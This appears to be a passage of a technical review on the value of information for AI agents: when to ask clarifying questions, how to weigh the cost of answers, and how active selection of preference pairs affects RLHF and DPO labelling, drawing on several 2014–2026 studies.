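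EVOI can favour the other question. If the person would allow the carpet with probability 0.01 and the door with probability 0.99, asking about the carpet is worth 0.06 steps on average and asking about the door is worth 2.97.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten carpets placed at random. They compared their method with random questions and with a greedy method that adds features to the question a few at a time. The greedy method often found the best question when questions covered only a few features, but fell behind as they covered more. When the robot could ask about nearly everything, all the methods did well. The largest gap came with questions about four features when all ten were relevant. These trials scored each method by its maximum regret, which Zhang and colleagues' method is guaranteed to minimise, so the results show how much worse the alternatives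 do on that measure, not whether it is the right measure to use. In further tests, they gave each feature the same probability of being allowed and measured expected regret instead. Their method still beat the greedy one unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

### Stopping at a decision that is good enough

A person looking for a horror film may be happy with any of several, so a recommendation system doesn't need to find out which one they would like most. In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) assign each decision a region, the set of hypotheses under which that decision would be good enough. The agent asks questions until all the remaining hypotheses lie within one region. Regions can overlap, since more than one decision may be good enough under the same hypothesis.

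The agent lists every group of k hypotheses that do not all lie in one region. It weights each group by the product of its members' probabilities, then asks the question expected to eliminate the most weight. An answer eliminates a group if it rules out any of the group's members. When no groups are left, a single decision suits every remaining hypothesis. The size k depends on how the regions overlap, and is 2 if they don't.

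This rule gives the agent a reason to ask a question in Boutilier's ring of six outcomes, where no single question has any EVOI. There are six hypotheses, one for each neighbouring pair the user might like. If only the matching decision is good enough for each hypothesis, there are 15 groups of two. Asking whether the user likes one particular outcome leaves 1 group after a "yes" (probability 1/3) and 6 groups after a "no" (probability 2/3), so the number of groups falls from 15 to about 4.3 on average. Hypotheses that differ only in the colour of a missing cup would never form a group, because the same drink suits both.

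Javdani and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions is at most (k ln(1/p) + 1) times the minimum, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For the ring, this factor is about 4.6, so the guarantee is much weaker than the method's typical performance.

In a test on a database of 1,682 films, simulated users compared two films at a time. With eight regions and each film in two of them, the method needed 6.7 questions on average. A rule that eliminated as many films as possible with each question, which is volume removal for error-free answers, needed 8.5, and a myopic EVOI rule needed 10.3. In a second test, where a robot felt for a button before pressing it, the myopic rule did just as well as the method. Two or three touches were usually enough, so looking ahead mattered less.

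The method assumes that answers contain no errors, and its computing time can grow exponentially with k. With 12 regions in the film test, the method took 0.026 seconds for k = 2 and up to two minutes for k = 5.

### When plain information gain is a good choice

Computing information gain requires no planning, so an agent can evaluate many more questions in the same time. Information gain can also work better than a myopic EVOI rule over a series of questions. In Boutilier's ring, asking about one outcome has an information gain of 0.92 bits, so the agent asks, and after a few questions it knows enough to make the right decision.

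Bıyık and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a series of questions. An agent that always picks the question with the most information gain needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible series to obtain a fraction 1 − ε of the information that series would obtain. For 90% of the information, that is at most about 2.3 times as many. EVOI has no such guarantee, as the ring example shows. The proof treats the questions as a fixed set, though, so it does not directly cover an agent that chooses each question based on earlier answers.

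Ease of answering is a weaker argument for choosing information gain over EVOI. Information gain favours questions people can answer reliably, but so does EVOI if it uses the same response model. The user studies showed that questions chosen by information gain were easier than those chosen by volume removal, but did not show that they were easier than those chosen by EVOI. Both measures depend on how accurately the response model predicts which questions people find easy.

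The strongest argument is that the agent may not know what it will have to do later. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use in other environments, since it ignores everything that doesn't matter for the present task. Suppose someone will buy a second cup with probability p, and a drink in the right cup is worth 1 more than a drink in the wrong one. Asking about the colour now then has an EVOI of 0.5p. With p = 0.1 this is 0.05, compared with 2 for asking about the drink. An agent that can estimate how likely its future tasks are should average the EVOI over them. If it can't, information gain at least gives it a reason to learn about preferences that have no use yet.

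## When is an answer worth its cost?

Answering a question takes a person's time and may delay the task. If the agent can express this cost in the same units as the reward, it can compare it with the question's expected gain (its EVOI). The simplest rule is to ask the question whose EVOI exceeds its cost by the most, update on the answer, and repeat until no question is worth its cost.

This rule is myopic, meaning it evaluates one question at a time. When it favours asking, the agent should normally ask, because asking one question and then acting is better than acting at once. The exception is when the agent would lose less by getting the same information through acting. The rule may be wrong when it favours stopping, because several answers can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

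### Answers that are worth more together

A single answer to "Coffee or tea?" that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. Suppose two people answer, each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree with probability 0.52, and the drink they name then has an expected value of 10 × 0.36/0.52, or about 6.92. If they disagree, the assistant brings juice. The overall expected value is 6.48, so the two answers together are worth 0.48. If each answer costs 0.1, the assistant should buy both, but the myopic rule buys neither because one answer alone is worth nothing.

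If each answer is right 80% of the time, the first is worth 2 and the second adds 0.32, so at the same cost per answer the myopic rule is to ask for both. This rule can still lead to stopping too early. The table shows the expected value of asking until one drink leads by a given number of answers, after subtracting 0.1 per answer, with the average number of answers in brackets.

| Lead at which the assistant stops | 60% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
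|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.90 (1.0) | 7.90 (1.0) |
| 2 | 6.54 (3.8) | 9.12 (2.9) |
| 3 | 6.90 (8.1) | 9.36 (4.8) |
| 4 | 7.01 (13.4) | 9.30 (6.6) |
| 5 | 6.92 (19.2) | 9.16 (8.3) |

With 80% accuracy, the best plan is to stop asking at a lead of three. The myopic rule is to stop at two, because one more answer cannot change the choice. If coffee leads by two and the next answer is "tea", coffee is still the best drink. Following the myopic rule loses 0.24. With 60% accuracy, the best plan is to stop at a lead of four. The myopic rule is never to ask, which loses 1.01.

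An agent can avoid stopping too early by asking questions until the EVPI falls below a threshold, as the interview program of Chajewska and colleagues did. But it may then keep asking too long, because the EVPI can be large even when none of the available questions would reduce it.

### The first scrap of information

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under two conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If information is ever useful, its marginal value must therefore rise over some range. Chade and Schlee explain the conditions in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2001). First, the probabilities of the possible answers must change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. Second, as the amount falls to zero, the agent's best action after every answer must approach the action it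 would take without asking.

Both conditions hold in the drinks example if accuracy measures the amount of information. Raising the accuracy from 50% to 60% gains nothing, and every further percentage point gains 0.1. Suppose the assistant can buy any accuracy at a fixed price per point above 50%. Perfect accuracy takes 50 points and gains 4, so the assistant should buy all 50 if the price is below 0.08 per point and none if it is above. Chade and Schlee note the general consequence that demand for information can jump as its price changes, and that agents will not buy small quantities.

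The second condition fails if the agent starts out undecided. With no juice in the house, coffee and tea are equally good, and even an answer that is right 51% of the time is worth 0.1. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) relates the value of information to the range of beliefs over which the agent's present choice stays best. Juice stays best while the probability of reward 1 is from 0.4 to 0.6. The first 60% answer moves this probability to the edge of that range, where juice ties with the drink named. The second answer can break the tie, so it is worth 0.48 even though the first was worth nothing.

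They also analyse actions that can vary continuously, such as how much milk to add. A slight change in belief then leads to a slight change in the action. For small changes, the value of information is roughly proportional to the square of the change in belief, so the first small piece of information has some value, but very little.

The result also depends on how the amount of information is measured. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) measures it by how far the agent's belief is expected to move, for example by the expected reduction in entropy. If the agent gets the most useful source that provides each amount of information, the first small amount always has a positive marginal value, and returns never increase. If the agent instead gets the least useful source for each amount, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

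For example, the 60% answer has an information gain of about 0.029 bits and is worth nothing. A source that reveals the truth with probability 0.029, and otherwise gives no answer, has the same information gain but is worth 0.029 × 4, or about 0.12. An agent with little to spend may therefore do better with occasional reliable answers than with frequent poor ones.

### Paying to see the reward

In the drinks example, the assistant asks all its questions before it acts. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that acts many times and can observe the reward after any action at a fixed cost c. It receives the reward whether or not it observes it. Their examples include a clinical trial in which measuring each patient's outcome requires an expensive test.

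In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of K options with unknown average rewards. If each observation of a reward costs c, the agent's regret over n steps is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option, plus the total cost of its observations. An ordinary bandit agent, which observes every reward for free, loses little while comparing two nearly equal options because both earn almost the same reward. An agent that pays for observations loses at least c on each one, however close the options are. Its worst-case regret therefore grows as n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). For 10,000 steps, these powers are about 464 and 100.

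The best strategy is to pay for observations for some number of steps and then never again. An agent that declines to look once has no reason to look later, because it has learned nothing new and has fewer steps left in which to use what it might learn. Finding when to stop is hard. For rewards of 0 or 1, exact planning over beliefs with K options and n steps involves on the order of n^(2K) states, which is 10⁴⁸ for six options and 10,000 steps. Standard exploration methods do not help, because they choose between options but do not determine when to pay. Greedy calculation stops too soon, because one more observation rarely changes which option looks best.

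Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that asks how many observations it would take to change the agent's mind. Let m be the estimated number of observations in a row that would bring the second-best option level with the best, and let L be the expected loss from committing to the best option now. The agent pays to look only if

c · m < α · L,

where α is a setting that the designer chooses. In the drinks example with c = 0.1 and α = 1, this rule stops at a lead of three when answers are 80% accurate, which is the best stopping point. With 60% accuracy it continues to a lead of seven, well past the best one. It still nets about 6.33, more than the 6 from bringing juice without asking.

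In simulations with 10,000 steps and prices of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across prices. Two of the alternatives sometimes did badly because they ignored the price.

In an MDP, the agent can also save money by not looking at rewards it can't avoid. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so the reward for being in that position cannot affect any choice. Krueger and colleagues tested two approaches, with prices of 1 and 10 and 4,096 episodes. One looks at each state and action the same number of times, N, and chooses N by simulating the remaining episodes. The other sets a separate number for each state and action:

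N(s, a) = k · (episodes left) · (value of knowing r(s, a)) / c.

The second approach did better in a Y-shaped corridor, where only the two states at the ends of the branches are worth looking at. The first did better in a straight chain of states and in a small grid. An agent that never looked did remarkably well in the chain at the higher cost. Krueger and colleagues say that these tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

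The formula may partly explain the mixed results. They set k to 1, so N looks cost as much as perfect knowledge of that reward would be worth over all the remaining episodes. An agent that used all N looks could at best break even, although it may stop sooner as its estimates change. They suggest that a smaller k might work better.

Assuming that each answer reduces the reward by a fixed amount is also a simplification. In a monitored MDP, whether the agent sees its reward depends on a second process, the monitor. The monitor has its own state, and the agent may be able to influence it. For example, the assistant may see how someone reacts to a drink only if that person is in the kitchen. Suppose fetching the person reduces the reward by 1, after which they stay and give as many independent 60% answers as the assistant likes. The first answer alone is worth nothing, so a myopic assistant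 never fetches them. But with enough answers the assistant can become almost certain of the favourite, which brings the total reward close to 9 instead of 6.

### Whom to ask

An agent may also be able to choose whom to ask. Suppose the person who will have the drink is busy, so asking them costs 1, and their answer is right 80% of the time. Asking a flatmate costs 0.1, and each flatmate is right 60% of the time. One answer from the person nets 7.00. Asking flatmates until one drink leads by four nets 7.01, but requires more than 13 flatmates on average. With only five flatmates, the gain is at most 0.83 even if asking them costs nothing, so the assistant should ask the person. A myopic rule would never ask the flatmates, however many there were.

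The calculation assumes that the flatmates' mistakes are independent. If they all rely on the same rumour, the second answer adds no information. Neither does asking one person the same question twice.

The agent also has to know how reliable each respondent is, and whether they are describing the right person's tastes or their own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the feedback used to train language models as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to another. An agent that treats every respondent as equally reliable will overpay for some answers and give too little weight to others. (In training, developers more often work within a fixed labelling budget than with a price per answer.)

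### Assistants that decide whether to ask

In 2026, several groups applied these ideas to assistants built on language models, whose users often leave out something important. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method that keeps asking questions while their estimated value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) introduces REVOIR, which also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a mistake later. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that was trained to ask better questions and tested with real people. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) studies several assistants that share one person's attention.

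The groups measured the cost of asking in different ways:

| Study | Cost of asking | Who answered | How gains and costs share a scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | A fixed price per question, from 0.01 to 0.20 | No human participants | The researchers gave each correct result a value and set the price in the same units |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, question answering | Words beyond a budget | A language model playing the user | An answer scores 0 to 1, and a message of twice the budget costs 1 |
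| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, household tasks | 0.0005 per question | A simulated user | The gain is the share of preferences satisfied, from 0 to 1 |
| Pranav and colleagues | No price; the user decides when to stop | Simulated users in training, 76 people in the final test | Each participant weighed effort against results |
| Wang and colleagues | Delay, searches, notifications and answers | A scripted person | The researchers assumed a weight for each cost and added them up |

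Dong and colleagues had a language model list what the user might want and assign a probability to each possibility. For each question it could ask, the model also predicted the possible answers and re-estimated its probabilities given each one. They tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the combined guessing and diagnosis test, a correct animal scored 1 and a correct diagnosis scored 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, a question was worth asking if it raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than half a percentage point, or the chance of a correct animal by more than five percentage points.

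The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 settings. This is a demanding comparison, because the researchers tuned the alternatives, such as asking until the model is 90% confident, separately for each task and price. But when they varied the price in the combined test with Gemini, the method lost at the two highest prices:

| Price per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
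|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

Each total appears to cover eleven games, since a rule that always asks five questions loses 55 times the price of a question. With accurate probabilities, a myopic rule may ask too few questions, but on average it does no worse than asking none. A total below zero in the last row therefore suggests that the model overestimated what its questions would achieve, or had bad luck. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals, and the diagnoses carried the highest stakes.

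### When the user can correct mistakes

Suppose the right drink is worth 10, and the assistant can either ask which drink the person wants, getting an error-free answer at a cost of 1, or just bring coffee. Coffee is wrong half the time, and the person then sends it back and asks for tea, at a cost of 1.5. Asking first nets 10 − 1 = 9, and bringing coffee nets an average of 10 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 9.25, so the assistant should not ask. With these odds, acting first is better if a correction costs less than twice as much as a question. If the mistake were irreversible, asking would be better.

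REVOIR makes this comparison with a language model's estimates. The model proposes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates asking a question and acting on the answer, as well as acting now and having the user accept or correct the result. It asks only if asking has the higher expected value after costs.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a simulated user who could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting corrections, while every other method needed more. With the larger GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections, methods based on information gain or entropy gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. Ordinary assistants asked very few questions above a low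 level of reasoning effort, so longer reasoning did not solve the problem for them.

Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic quality scores in 41 of 57. The simulation is therefore plausible, but disagreement rates of about 19% and 28% are large enough to matter when methods perform similarly.

In the household test, an assistant had to prepare meals for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with about 44% for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. These results used examples of other users' preferences. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%.

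Better decisions about when to ask cannot explain the whole lead, because REVOIR with examples also beat, by about 6 points, an assistant that always asked. It must also have made better use of the information it had. The test provides little evidence about questions with a high cost. At a cost of 0.0005, a question is worth asking if it raises the share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points, so REVOIR asked few questions because it estimated that more would add almost nothing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is myopic, and in this test it may have missed questions that are useful only in combination.

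### What people count as a cost

Pranav and colleagues let participants decide when an assistant should stop asking questions. Each participant saw a photograph and wrote a request for a similar image. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time. Each participant completed six rounds, three with a trained assistant and three with the same model before training. Participants could earn a bonus for good results.

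The researchers trained the assistant on detailed image descriptions with some of the details hidden. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered. In simulation, training raised this share from 28% to 78% with the same number of questions. When the trained assistants could choose when to stop, which their training had not covered, they usually asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

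The results with people depend on how one measures effort:

| Average per round | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 2.81 | 4.90 |
| Words in the conversation | 267 | 195 |
| Seconds | 440 | 534 |
| Gain in image similarity | 0.016 | 0.009 |

The trained assistant asked longer questions and got longer answers. It used 43% fewer questions and 18% less time but 37% more words, so it would do better under a fixed penalty per question and worse under a fixed penalty per word. A per-question penalty also gives an agent an incentive to pack more into each question. Time may be a better measure, though the researchers caution that none of these figures measures how tiring the questions were. The task also gave people a fixed target to look at, and they may answer less readily when they have not yet decided what they want.

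### Sharing one person's attention

When several agents work for the same person, answering one of them delays the others. Wang and colleagues model a set of tasks that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search existing records for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available in each period with probability a and can answer one question at a time. Each unfinished task adds a delay cost w per period, and searches, notifications and answers each have a separate cost.

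An agent that has other work to do may ask sooner. With nothing else to do, it loses little time by searching for the answer first. When work remains, searching delays that work, but the agent can keep working while the person answers. In one example, adding a unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75, and asking early is still the best plan. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's time.

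The order in which the person should answer depends on the whole set of tasks. Suppose the person is always available and three agents are waiting:

- Task A is urgent (delay cost 4), and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the information itself.
- Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance.
- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5 and no chance.

With only A and B, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. With C added, answering B first is better, at 7.36 instead of 7.65, because A will probably be resolved without the person, who is then free to answer C. No score computed for each task separately can give the right order in both cases, because A and B are the same in each.

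Calculating the best plan for many tasks takes too long, so Wang and colleagues estimate each plan's cost from pairs of tasks. For each pair, they calculate how much more the tasks cost when they share one person than when each has its own. If both tasks can only wait for an answer, this extra cost is the smaller of their delay costs divided by *a*. They add these extra costs to the costs of the separate tasks and choose the plan with the lowest estimated total.

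In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average. A policy that ignored the other tasks cost 1.24% more, and one that always asked cost 31% more. This policy's advantage over the one that ignored the other tasks grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. But it relies on a good estimate of the person's availability. When the estimate was too low by 0.2, the policy that ignored the other tasks did slightly better.

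They also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, four at a time, with a scripted person who was available a quarter of the time. In the hardest setting, a search cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success. For an agent with nothing else to do, a successful search avoided the 0.5 cost of an answer and an average wait of four periods at 1 each, so a search was worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than it cost. If one other task was also waiting, a success saved that task four periods too, which raised the value of a search to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, more than it cost.

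The pairwise policy therefore made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks, while the policy that ignored the other tasks made no searches and asked 4.0 questions. The pairwise policy's costs were 11% lower on average. This was close to the 9% that the model predicted, but there were only ten sets, and the standard deviation was 27 percentage points. The two policies behaved identically when the person was always available and searches had a high cost. The agent in this model cannot act on a guess and let the person correct it, an option that made many of REVOIR's questions unnecessary.

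## How much labelling does active selection of comparisons save?

Training a language model on people's preferences may take many thousands of comparisons, each a label that records which of two responses someone preferred. Developers usually have far more pairs of responses than they can afford to label, so they can either draw pairs at random or choose them (active selection). Reported savings in labels from active selection range from none to more than 90%, depending on where the responses come from and whether the developers want an accurate reward model or a better language model.

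### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model converts each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called features. In the simplest kind of reward model, the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Let z be the features of response A minus those of response B, and let w be the list of weights. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(A over B) = σ(w · z), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

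The developers choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If zᵢ is the features of the preferred response in comparison i minus those of the rejected one, they

maximise Σᵢ log σ(w · zᵢ).

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, this is logistic regression applied to differences between features. In practice, developers usually train the rest of the network too, so the features change along with the weights.

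If two responses are equally polite, comparing them tells us nothing about how much people value politeness, so the choice of pairs matters. Thirty responses to a prompt make 435 possible pairs. Once the developers have generated the responses, a program predicts the reward of each one and how uncertain that prediction is, then picks a pair. An annotator labels the pair, the program updates the reward model, and the cycle repeats.

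Developers can also use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. Training on a pair raises the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, compared with the same ratio under a fixed copy of the model.

### Selection by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues tried an early form of active selection in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

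In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that using an ensemble of language reward models to select comparisons did no better than random sampling. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its uncertainty estimates were only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained model.

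Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues had more success in 2024. According to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), they found that using uncertainty to choose responses can significantly improve a reward model, but they kept the language model fixed. Asghari's group, which includes Dwaracherla, updates both models after every 64 prompts. With a 9-billion-parameter language model, the group needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary offline training on 200,000.

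That is a saving of more than 90%, but it isn't due to selection alone. Offline training collects all its comparisons from the starting model, while the new method uses responses from the model as it improves. The new method also includes a small change to the training signal that prevents performance from collapsing. A reward model trained on human feedback both supplied the labels and judged the final results. Asghari and colleagues expect that a million labels would match a billion with offline training, but this extrapolates the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they tested.

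Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also report significant gains over randomly chosen pairs when labels are scarce. They varied the method of evaluating responses as well as the sampling, so their gains don't show the effect of selection alone either.

### Pairs with a large gap in quality

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, kept the prompts the same and changed only the rule for choosing pairs of responses. Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered each of about 60,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. Twenty small networks, built on top of one larger network, predicted the reward of each response. The average of their predictions served as the estimate and the spread as the uncertainty. A large language model acted as the annotator and scored responses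 from 1 to 5.

They then used each set of pairs to fine-tune the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the change in score from the starting model, in percentage points. The tests were GSM8K (mathematics), IFEval (instruction following), TruthfulQA (truthfulness), AlpacaEval 2 (chat response quality) and RewardBench 2 (reward model accuracy).

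| Pair chosen for each prompt | Responses judged | Maths | Instructions | Truthfulness | Chat | Mean of the four | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | – | +3.9 | +2.5 | +5.5 | +3.0 | +3.7 | +29.5 |
| Random | 2 | +2.4 | +2.8 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best of four random responses, and one of the other three | 4 | +3.7 | −0.1 | +3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
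| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | +2.2 | −1.6 | +15.0 | +28.9 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| A large and a small Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | 0 | +5.5 | +4.7 | +13.0 | +31.6 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | +1.1 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses that may be the best (DTS) | 2 | +1.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +3.7 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Likely best response and its strongest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 2 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +2.7 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
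| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | +5.5 | +5.0 | +14.3 | +25.9 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +4.0 | +2.5 | +13.7 | +28.1 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues introduced DRTS and DeltaUCB, two methods that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones, so they claim the methods need as little as one-sixth of the labels. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels to match the full original dataset.

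Choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning, and about as good for reward models. It mostly selected responses from small, older models, whose quality is hard to predict. The two rules designed to find the best response also did badly. They tended to pair two good responses, with average scores of about 4.9 and 4.6 under DTS, compared with 4.8 and 2.0 under DRTS.

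The advantage for reward models may not be real. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection five times, the average gains were 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 from a single run with random pairs. They had tuned the settings separately for reward models and for fine-tuning, which may explain part of the drop. The fine-tuning gains held up better, at 11.4 for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB. On three other sets of prompts, DRTS produced two to three times the fine-tuning gain of random pairs.

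The benefit also depends on the fine-tuning method. With all the labels, DRTS beat random pairs by 8.1 points under DPO, 3.5 under IPO, and 1.5 under SimPO. The SimPO difference is no larger than the typical variation between repeated runs, although DRTS still got close to its best result with fewer labels.

DeltaQwen had the highest mean under DPO without using any labels. It treats a 32-billion-parameter model's response as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. Much of the benefit under DPO therefore seems to come from training on a good response paired with a bad one, rather than from annotators' judgments of which is better. If a program is 98% sure which response the annotator will prefer, the label can provide at most 0.14 bits of information on average. The pair may still be an excellent training example, but the developers hardly need to have it labelled. DeltaQwen did much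 worse for reward models, so labels on varied responses still matter there.

The one-sixth figure also leaves out some earlier labelling. The larger network that supplied the features was an existing reward model, chosen because it was already good at predicting preferences. Developers in a specialist field without such a model might save less.

### Pairs from the model in training

In online DPO, both responses come from the model that the developers are training. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection in this setting with four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Their rule first selects the prompts for which the model is least certain what to write, measured by entropy. From these prompts it takes the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by DPO,

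β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π(y | x) is the model's present probability of giving response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability in the fixed copy, and β is a setting that controls how far the model may drift from that copy. The annotators were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. Random and active selection had the same number of labels.

Oh and colleagues measured the win rate, or how often an automated judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model. With the 7-billion-parameter model and the GPT-5 judges, the win rate was 53% to 58% for random selection and 49% to 52% for active selection, so active selection hardly improved on the starting model.

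But the win rate can be misleading. In one example, Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%. The researchers therefore also checked the models' accuracy on standard benchmarks.

By that measure, active selection sometimes helped. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless, random selection reduced accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with one reward model and 12.4 with another, while active selection left average accuracy almost unchanged. But each average comes from only three runs, and the standard deviations for random selection were about 16 and 14 points, so one or two collapsed runs could account for each drop. With Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 9.4 points under active selection and rose by 1.1 under random selection. These results are weak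 evidence that active selection prevents collapses in general.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | 30 models of very different sizes | The model in training |
| Selection rule | Large gaps predicted by a separate reward model | Uncertain prompts, then large gaps predicted by the model in training |
| Compared with | Random pairs, other rules and existing datasets | Random pairs |
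| Annotator | One large language model | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Measure | Benchmarks, at several numbers of labels | Win rate and benchmarks, at one number of labels |

Both rules select pairs of responses with large gaps in quality, but there are no such pairs if all the responses are about equally good. Melikidze and colleagues tested this by changing the set of models that wrote the responses. With all 30 models, DRTS gained 11.2 points on average. With only the 15 largest, it gained 1.7, less than random pairs gained with all 30. With the five largest and five smallest, it gained 9.0. Responses from a single model probably vary less than those from 30, which may explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

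Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion about prompts. For each prompt, they calculated how much the predicted probability of preferring one response to another varies across pairs of responses. This variance is low for "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets similar responses, and high for a request for help with hacking, where responses range from a refusal to full instructions. They proved that the size of a DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so training on low-variance prompts can't change the model much. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on all of them. Like Melikidze and colleagues, they relied on an existing reward model to select prompts.

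Melikidze and colleagues could estimate a saving because they trained on smaller and larger numbers of labels. Oh and colleagues compared only final results after the same number of labels, so they would have missed an early advantage from active selection that later disappeared. They also tested only one selection rule, and a better one might have beaten random selection.

### The cost of choosing

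Active selection replaces some labelling with computation. Oh and colleagues report that a cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Since active selection didn't consistently improve the results, the extra time was mostly wasted.

Melikidze and colleagues used about 600 hours of GPU time to generate 30 responses to every prompt, another 600 to judge all of them, and 32 to select pairs. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, which take about 40 hours to generate and 40 to judge. Active selection on one-sixth of the prompts would take about 100 hours to generate 30 responses per prompt, about 5 to select pairs, and about 7 to judge those pairs.

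By this rough estimate, if a language model does the labelling, active selection takes about 112 hours of computing in total and random selection takes 80, so active selection wouldn't save any computing. If people do the labelling, active selection takes about 65 more hours of computing than random selection but saves 50,000 labels, which is almost certainly worth it.

Better ways of tracking uncertainty can also reduce computation. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) track uncertainty in only a few combinations of a neural network's parameters and choose comparisons by information gain. On simulated control tasks, their method ran much faster than four common alternatives, including training several networks, and used labels at least as efficiently.

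### What a label-complexity bound promises

A label-complexity bound gives a number of labels sufficient for an algorithm to reach a stated goal with a stated probability. Most bounds for preference learning are worst-case, so they cover even the hardest problem of a given type. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that the error in these bounds typically shrinks in proportion to d/√T, where d is the number of features and T the number of labels. Under such a bound, halving the error takes four times as many labels, even if the problem is easy.

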